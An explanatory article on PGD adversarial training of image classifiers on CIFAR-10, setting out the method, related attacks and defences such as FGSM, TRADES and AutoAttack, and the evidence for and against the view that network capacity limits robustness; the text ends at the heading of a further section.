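# PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the dispute over model capacity

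## How PGD adversarial training works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer the same when an image is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. PGD, an attack algorithm, searches near each training image for a version on which the current network does badly, and the network learns from that version instead of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in the form that most later work builds on, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified 45.8% of test images correctly under attack, and they argued that robustness requires a much larger network than ordinary accuracy does. Other researchers have since attributed the low figure to training settings or to a shortage of training images. All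 of them use the same objective and mostly the same family of networks.

### Images, attacks and the threat model

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. "Pixel value" here means any one of those numbers.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limits make up the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of valid images $z$ whose distance from the original $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$, and the usual limit is 8 on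 the 0 to 255 scale. All 3,072 values may change at once, each up or down, as long as none leaves the valid range. Most papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which a few round down slightly to 0.031.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early account of why shifting each input by only 8/255 can mislead a classifier. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, that change is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights are equally large, it typically shifts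 the total by less than twice the size of one weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack needs naming because it can miss adversarial examples that exist. For an ordinary deterministic network, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

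### The saddle-point objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

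Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\delta$ is one of them. The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the network fixed and looks for the allowed change to $x$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over images. A problem that minimises over one variable the maximum over another is called a saddle-point problem, and statisticians have studied such problems since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

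A small value of $\rho$ is attractive because if the loss on an image is small at the worst point in $\mathcal{S}$, it is small at every point, and no permitted attack on that image can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a deep network is a badly non-concave function of its input. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. Any practical attack gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, and training reduces that bound. Whether the true maximum also falls depends on how good the attack is.

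### From one step to many

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the image, not the weights. For each pixel value, it gives the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM uses only the sign and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. For logistic regression, a linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient can change before the step ends, so the corner of the box that FGSM chooses from the gradient at the centre may not be the worst point.

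Training against an attack as crude as FGSM can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 8$. It classified 90.3% of clean test images correctly, 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed ones and 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. The higher accuracy on FGSM-perturbed images than on clean ones is a sign of the problem, since an attack should not make images easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and a network can overfit to these without becoming robust to any others.

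PGD takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Kurakin and co-workers had already proposed an iterated FGSM, which Carlini and Wagner describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016): smaller steps, with the result clipped to the same $\varepsilon$. The version for adversarial training starts from a random point:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

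- $\delta^{(k)}$ is the perturbation after $k$ steps. The attack draws $\delta^{(0)}$ at random from $\mathcal{S}$.
- $\nabla_{\delta} L$ is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is exactly zero).
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which returns the nearest point of $\mathcal{S}$. For the $\ell_\infty$ limit this is simple clipping: anything above $+\varepsilon$ becomes $+\varepsilon$, anything below $-\varepsilon$ becomes $-\varepsilon$. A further clip keeps the pixel value itself between 0 and 255.

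The word "descent" is confusing in a method that climbs, but the procedure is gradient descent on the negative loss. (The formula as Mądry and colleagues print it also omits the step index on $x$ inside the gradient. Read literally, it would reuse the first gradient forever. Gowal and colleagues print the index.)

### One pixel value by hand

For CIFAR-10, the 2017 settings were $\varepsilon = 8$ and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with an original value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. The table shows how its offset from 120 changes for three starting points.

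| Start | Gradient signs | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always + | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| +5 | + + − − + + + | +7 | +8 | +6 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +8 |
| −8 | always + | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 |

If the value starts at 0, it reaches the edge at the fourth step, and the projection keeps it there. If it starts at +5, the second step would take it to +9, but the projection limits it to +8. The sign of the slope then flips twice, because the other 3,071 values have also moved and the slope is different at the new image. FGSM can't make this correction because it computes the slope only once.

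With these settings, the value that starts at −8 cannot reach +8. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 units, but the allowed range spans 16, so the value stops at +6 even though every gradient pointed upwards. Any start below −6 also falls short, by at most 2. With a uniform random start, this affects one value in eight when the best move is steadily upwards. The effect is small, and it does not occur in the 20-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used as their hardest test, or in the ten-step training attack of Gowal and colleagues, who found no significant benefit in using more than ten steps.

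### One training iteration

A single training iteration runs as follows, with the batch size and augmentation from Gowal and colleagues and the attack settings from 2017.

1. Take 128 training images. Pad each by four pixels, crop it at random back to 32 by 32, and flip some of them left to right.
2. Draw a random starting perturbation for each image within the ±8 limit.
3. Run seven PGD steps on every image. The weights stay fixed throughout.
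4. Freeze the perturbations. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights once by stochastic gradient descent and throw the perturbations away.

The network trains only on the perturbed images, and each clean image serves only as the centre of the region PGD searches. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on both, weighting the clean loss and the FGSM loss equally. Mądry and colleagues also saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times on one batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used. The baseline run of Gowal and colleagues goes through the training set 200 times, about 78,000 iterations, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters.

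Step 3 takes most of the computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven steps plus the weight update require eight forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that training is usually more than ten times slower.

### Danskin's theorem

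Step 4 treats each perturbation as a constant, although PGD would have produced a different perturbation if the weights were different. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed the same problem with FGSM. The derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attacker would respond to a change in the weights.

A classical result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, explains why this need not matter. Write $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} g(\theta,\delta)$. Suppose that $\mathcal{S}$ is compact, that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that this gradient is continuous in both arguments. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

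$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \sup_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is exactly one, $\phi$ is differentiable and $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. So the recipe is sound under these conditions: find the worst perturbation, hold it still, differentiate the ordinary loss there, and the result is the true gradient of the worst-case loss.

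Real networks violate the theorem's conditions in two ways that Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. First, max-pooling and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, put kinks in the loss, so its gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero and that training will not land on one in practice, which seems reasonable. The second and larger problem is that PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem requires a global one. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region $\mathcal{S}'$ of $\mathcal{S}$ in which the local maximum is the global one. This shows progress against the perturbation PGD found, but doesn't guarantee any against a worse one elsewhere in $\mathcal{S}$.

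Their corollary is also stronger than the theorem supports. They state that a step against the gradient at *any* maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. This can be false when maximisers are tied. Let $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that $\phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. For $\delta = 1$ the gradient is 1, so a step against it moves $\theta$ below zero and increases $|\theta|$. The proof shows only that moving *along* the gradient raises the loss. Concluding that moving against it lowers the loss requires a single maximiser. Exact ties may be rare in a trained network, but near-ties seem common (many appeared in the next experiment), and with near-ties a weight update of ordinary size could lower the loss at one maximum and raise it at another.

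The theorem motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works on these networks. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, which is direct evidence of progress against at least PGD.

### The evidence for PGD as the inner solver

Whether that progress carries over to other attacks depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the allowed box around each example and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

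For each image, PGD runs from different random starting points ended at similar losses, with no outliers. Pairs of end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box of allowed perturbations, at angles close to 90 degrees, and the loss dipped along the line between them. PGD was evidently reaching many separate maxima of nearly equal height. Madry et al. therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such "first-order" attacks.

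It is good evidence, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist. If the starting points that lead to such a maximum fill a millionth of the box, 100,000 random starts have only about a one in ten chance of hitting any of them. Because the box has 3,072 dimensions, that region could be much smaller than a millionth of its volume.

The runs also share an algorithm, a loss function and a fixed step size, which partly explains why their losses are similar. Croce and Hein later reached higher losses on the 2017 networks by using an adaptive step size. Similar losses also don't guarantee that every start gives the same classification, because an image can be so close to the decision boundary that a slightly higher maximum changes the result. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty lowered accuracy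 under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%.

### TRADES

The PGD objective has no separate term for clean images, and hence no dial for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, the variant that Zhang and colleagues proposed, has one. It rests on a simple identity. A network fails on an image under attack either because it already gets the clean image wrong, or because it gets the clean image right but a decision boundary lies within reach of the attacker. Robust error is therefore natural error plus what they call boundary error, and the loss has a term for each. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues:

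$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{xent}}\big(f(x;\theta), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, f(x;\theta)\big).$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. The second term doesn't use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

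The inner attack is still PGD, but it maximizes the divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. It cannot start at the clean image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little Gaussian noise to the image.

The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the paper) sets how much clean accuracy is traded for robustness. The paper illustrates the two extremes with a line on which the classes alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A weight near zero leads to a classifier that follows the stripes, which makes no clean errors but fails everywhere under attack. A very large weight leads to one that always answers "positive", which is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

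CIFAR-10 falls in between. Their ResNet-18, a small residual network, had 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at a weight of 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at a weight of 5. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by about 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. Two TRADES networks can thus differ by several points of robust accuracy merely because they were trained with different values of this weight, and a comparison that leaves out clean accuracy will not show this.

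### AutoAttack

Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, researchers needed a common one. Since 2020 most have used AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks with all their settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a PGD that begins with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, going back to the best point so far;
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, which compares the gaps between the network's raw class scores and so does not depend on their overall scale, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
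- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack combines different attacks because one that works well on one network can fail almost completely on another, and two with equal success rates may break different images. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's AutoAttack accuracy next to its clean accuracy, and gives a lower robust accuracy where another evaluation has found one.

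### Wide residual networks and capacity

Most of the networks in this dispute are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, designed for ordinary image classification. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathcal{F}(x_l, \mathcal{W}_l).$$

In their standard block, $\mathcal{F}$ consists of two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters. The network starts with a 16-channel convolution, followed by three groups of blocks with $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels, at resolutions of 32, 16 and 8 pixels a side. The widening factor $k$ is the second number in the network's name, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the base number of channels. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as six times the number of blocks per group,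 plus four.

| Network | Blocks per group | Widening factor | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 10 | 36 million |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 20 | 186 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 16 | 267 million |

The parameter counts come from Gowal and colleagues. Parameters grow in proportion to the number of blocks but with the square of the width, because a 3 by 3 convolution from $c$ channels to $c$ channels has $9c^2$ weights. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-20 multiplies the blocks by 1.25 and the squared width by 4, so the parameter count should grow fivefold, which is close to the increase in the table.

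The 2017 network has two names. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, trace it to a design labelled "w32-10 wide", while Zhang and colleagues call the same architecture WRN-34-10. With five blocks per group, the formula gives a depth of 34. Counting only the 3 by 3 convolutions and the final classification layer gives 32, which is presumably the source of the "w32-10" label.

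Capacity means how complicated a function a network can represent. Nobody measures it directly for networks of this size, so researchers use width, depth or parameter count instead. These measures can rank networks differently. WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10 have almost the same number of parameters, 35.7 and 36.5 million, but the first is deeper and the second is wider. A network may also fail to learn a function it can represent. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014, a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that resists adversarial examples, but the training algorithm may not find it.

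## The case that model capacity limits robustness

PGD adversarial training can minimise its worst-case loss and still produce a poor network if the smallest achievable loss is large. Mądry and colleagues based their case for larger networks on this point. They argued that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the smallest achievable loss depends entirely on the architecture, because training only chooses the weights and the architecture determines which functions those weights can express. If no choice of weights gives a low loss, neither a stronger attack nor longer training will produce a robust network. The remedy is then an architecture that can represent more complicated functions.

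### Boxes instead of points

A robust classifier must put the whole box of permitted changes around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, not just the image itself, as in ordinary classification. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. If the points become squares representing the permitted changes, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more crooked boundary avoids them all.

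Three points are enough to put numbers on this. Let one class contain (0, 0) and (10, 10), and let the other contain (6, 4). A straight line with weights $w$ and offset $b$ keeps every box whole only if

$$y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) > \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 \quad \text{for every point } i,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the class, and the right-hand side is the most that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change the sum. The best line runs midway between (6, 4) and the diagonal, and it works only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. No other line does better, because a line with both outer boxes on one side also has the box around their midpoint (5, 5) on that side, and (5, 5) is only 1 away from (6, 4). Yet the boxes themselves stay apart until $\varepsilon$ reaches 3. A boundary with one corner separates them all the way: assign a point to the second class if its first coordinate is above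 3 and its second is below 7.

So a robust classifier can exist and still be out of reach for a simple family of functions. How much more complicated the boundary must be for photographs is a different matter, and the drawing can't settle it. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed classification tasks in which the gap is extreme. In these tasks a simple classifier has high accuracy, even under random noise, but every simple classifier fails under attack. Robust classifiers exist and are more complex, in some of the examples exponentially so. This proves that the capacity explanation is possible, though not that CIFAR-10 is such a task. (Later theorems, including one known as the law of robustness, try to say how large a network must be.)

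Mądry and colleagues later softened their claim slightly. In an earlier version of their paper, they wrote that robust classification needs "significantly larger capacity" than clean classification, but they dropped "significantly" in a later version.

### Two networks, three kinds of training

Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a copy ten times wider, the WRN-34-10, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. They trained both networks on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with $\varepsilon = 8$ for both attacks.

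| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Clean | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

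The accuracies are on test images. The training loss is the average cross-entropy on whichever kind of image the network trained on.

The training losses are the best evidence in the table for the capacity view. The narrow network reaches as low a loss as the wide one on clean images, so it has enough capacity to fit them. On PGD examples, its loss is about 300 times higher, at 1.11. That corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 33% for the correct class, compared with 98% for the wide network's loss of 0.0218. The narrow network did better than guessing evenly among the ten classes, which would give a loss of 2.30, but it was far from fitting the PGD examples. Widening the network removed most of that remaining loss.

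These are the losses that a particular training run reached, whereas the argument about architecture concerns the lowest loss that any weights could give, which gradient descent may have missed. The distinction matters for a claim about what narrow networks can represent, though it may not matter much to someone who wants a robust network.

Width by itself did little. With clean training, the wide network's accuracy under PGD was only 3.5%.

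### Why more width does not rescue FGSM training

FGSM training failed at both widths, and both networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had named this pattern "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label. A network can learn to exploit that information instead of becoming robust.

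The earlier version of the 2017 paper took label leaking as a sign of insufficient capacity, suggesting that a small network gives up accuracy on the original images to fit the perturbed ones. The table doesn't support this, because the effect grew with width. The narrow network was 3.5 points more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, and the wide one was 4.8 points more accurate. The later version omits the suggestion and attributes label leaking only to the attack.

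The wide FGSM-trained network was vulnerable to perturbations in more than one direction. Mądry and colleagues generated seven-step PGD images on an independently trained copy of the network, and the original misclassified all of them. Testing only with FGSM preceded by a small random perturbation would have missed this failure, because the network kept 95.0% accuracy under that attack.

FGSM training works better when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the loss is often close to linear across the whole box and one step ends near the point PGD would find. This did not hold at $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10, so the capacity argument applies only to networks trained against a sufficiently strong attack.

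### The wide network under each attack

Mądry and colleagues tested the wide PGD-trained network with attacks that used its gradients and with transfer attacks, which used adversarial images generated on other networks. Transfer attacks simulate an attacker who cannot inspect the target network. The CW attack uses PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner that directly compares the network's score for the correct class with its scores for wrong ones.

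| Attack | Steps | Network on which the attacker makes the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | the wide network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | the wide network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | the wide network itself | 45.8% |
| CW | 30 | the wide network itself | 46.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | independent PGD-trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD | 7 | independent PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
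| CW | 30 | independent PGD-trained copy | 78.7% |
| FGSM | 1 | copy trained on clean images | 85.6% |
| PGD | 7 | copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |

Adversarial images made on the clean-trained copy lower the network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. 20-step PGD is the strongest of the attacks that use the network's own gradients, and it reduces accuracy to 45.8%. Stronger attacks developed later reduced it further.

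The advantage of width shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Under FGSM, the wide PGD-trained network beats the narrow one by 4.4 percentage points. The gap is 2.9 points under seven-step PGD (50.0% against 47.1%) and 2.1 under 20-step PGD. With 10,000 test images, a gap of 2.1 points is about three times its sampling error, so it is probably not just chance in the choice of test images. But a single figure per network can't show how much results vary between training runs.

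Mądry and colleagues also conclude that attacks transfer less well between networks with greater capacity. When PGD images made on one PGD-trained network are tested on an independently trained copy, the copy's accuracy is 57.7% if both networks are narrow and 64.2% if both are wide. But the wide network also has higher accuracy on clean images. Relative to clean accuracy, the narrow copy loses 21.7 points and the wide one loses 23.1, so the transferred images do no less damage to the wide network. For networks trained on clean images, even the raw accuracy is lower for the wide pair, at 0.0% compared with 6.6% for the narrow pair.

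### Doubling a small network on MNIST

Two network sizes are too few to show a trend, so the 2017 paper relies on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to show one. The smallest network has two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled all three numbers, up to 16 times their original values, and repeated the three kinds of training at each size. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far larger than the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10.

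The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew. PGD training failed outright on the smallest networks, which ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn accurate classifiers from clean images. A network that gives every image the same class probabilities has a poor loss, but no attack can make it worse. An accurate network that fails under attack can have a much higher worst-case loss. If a network cannot be both accurate and robust, constant predictions may well give a lower value of the saddle-point objective.

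The largest network in the series, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, is the same size as the one used for the main MNIST results. That network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the paper's strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

The small networks may lack the capacity for robustness, but Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST networks used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter thresholds the image. It outputs zero for every pixel below some cut-off, so a small change to a dark pixel has no effect. A first layer with four filters could do the same. The later layers may need their size, or the spare filters may make the solution easier for gradient descent to find, in which case the small networks fail partly because training doesn't find it. Thresholding also suits digits, which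 are mostly black and white, far better than colour photographs. The series is good evidence that network size affects PGD training on MNIST, but weak evidence about how large a network CIFAR-10 needs.

### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, extended the case to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied depth instead of width, and trained residual networks of 152 to 638 layers entirely on PGD examples. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 instead of 8. Their attack ran for 2,000 steps and aimed at one wrong class, chosen at random for each image. A targeted attack is easier to withstand than one that succeeds with any wrong class, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

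| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Robust accuracy rose at every step, by a little over 2 points per doubling of depth. Xie and Yuille noted that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under ordinary training. They concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. (For the deepest network's clean accuracy, the paper's text gives 68.7%, but its results table gives 67.2%.)

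The contrast is real but smaller than the two figures make it look, because the ordinarily trained 152-layer network already classified 78.9% of images correctly and so had fewer errors left to remove. The extra depth removed about 4% of the remaining errors under PGD training and about 2% under ordinary training.

Training changes that left the network's size alone raised robust accuracy by as much as adding layers did. Leaving clean images out of the training batches raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%. Another change involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. When Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten of 110 passes through the training set, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, a larger gain than the network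 got from another 186 layers. Depth still had an effect, because the comparison across depths used the improved recipe throughout. But a gain of two or three points isn't enough to identify capacity as *the* limit.

Xie and Yuille took the steady rise in test accuracy as a sign that the 152-layer network underfits adversarial images. But underfitting means fitting the training images poorly, and test accuracy would rise in the same way if the network only generalised better.

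### Depth with extra images on CIFAR-10

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about training data, but it gives direct evidence of underfitting on CIFAR-10. After adding 200,000 images from a large web collection, labeled by another classifier, the researchers found that robust accuracy was low even on the training images. So they tried deeper networks, all with a widening factor of 8, and tested them with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn and keeps the most damaging result.

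| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-8 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| WRN-70-8 | 86.75% | 55.04% |
| WRN-106-8 | 86.46% | 56.30% |

The deepest network has 3.4 times as many blocks as the shallowest, and its robust accuracy is about 3 points higher with almost no change in clean accuracy. The extra images alone had a smaller effect, since the WRN-34-8 trained on them was only 0.77 points better than a TRADES network trained only on CIFAR-10, though the two also differed in width and training loss. A supporter of the capacity view can reasonably argue that the additional data helped mainly once the network was large enough to use it.

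Some of the underfitting may, however, come from the training loss rather than a shortage of capacity. The loss in these runs included a term, much like the second term of TRADES, that penalises changes in the prediction. Uesato and colleagues observed that, on the same schedule, robust accuracy on training images came close to 100% without this term and stayed below 80% with it. They also did not report a WRN-106-8 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which would have shown how much depth adds without the extra images.

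### Fitting the training images and generalising from them

In the 2017 experiment, widening the network cut the training loss about fiftyfold and raised robust test accuracy by 2.1 points. The improvements differ so much because the loss measures how well the network fits attacked training images, while robust test accuracy measures how often it correctly classifies attacked images it wasn't trained on.

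When a network misclassifies an image, the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. If the average loss is 0.0218, no more than about 3% of the PGD-perturbed training images can be misclassified. Uesato and colleagues also put this network's robust accuracy near 100% on its training images, but it was 45.8% on test images. When tested with PGD, then, the wide network has solved the problem in the drawing, because nearly all the boxes around the training images are on the correct side of its boundary. More than half of the boxes around new images are not, and failure to fit the training boxes cannot be the reason.

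The 2017 paper treats the training loss as the value of the saddle-point problem, but that problem averages over the whole distribution of images, while the training loss averages over only the 50,000 in the training set. The two can be very different for a network that has nearly memorised its training set. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to improve on 45.8%, and they may have been right, but the decision-boundary argument alone does not support that expectation.

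A shortage of training images could produce this pattern. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that, for a simple data distribution, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the model family or training algorithm. Three of them, Schmidt, Tsipras and Mądry, had also co-written the 2017 paper. If CIFAR-10 behaves like that distribution, a larger network could correctly classify every allowed perturbation of the training images and still fail on perturbations of new images.

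Defenders of the capacity view could reply that extra width can evidently improve generalisation even after a network has fitted its training set. In the 2017 table, the narrow and wide networks have practically the same training loss with clean training, but the wide one is 2.5 points more accurate on test images. The same could hold under PGD training, so a larger network than the 2017 one might be more robust even though it has nothing left to fit.

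Under PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1, so the drop from clean to robust accuracy grew from 35.7 to 41.5 points. This could mean that the wide network recognises more images but is no better at classifying them correctly under attack. A reading more favourable to width is that clean accuracy can be exchanged for robust accuracy, as the TRADES weight allows. If the wide network could make this exchange at a rate like that of the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained, its robust advantage over the narrow one *at equal clean accuracy* would be well above 2.1 points. The 2017 experiment had no way to adjust this trade-off, so this remains a conjecture about those two networks.

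The 2017 experiment trained two networks of different widths with one recipe, so it shows the effect of width under that recipe, subject to variation between runs. The narrow network might do better with other settings, and the recipe might suit one network more than the other. Two sizes are also too few to show whether the gains continue in larger networks, which later sweeps on CIFAR-10 examined. Settings could easily matter as much as size. Uesato and colleagues retrained a wide residual network with PGD adversarial training and gained about 3 points of robust accuracy over the 2017 result, which they attributed mainly to a much shorter learning-rate schedule. They presented this as an informal observation, but the gain was larger than the one from a hundredfold increase in parameters in 2017.

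## The case that training details matter more

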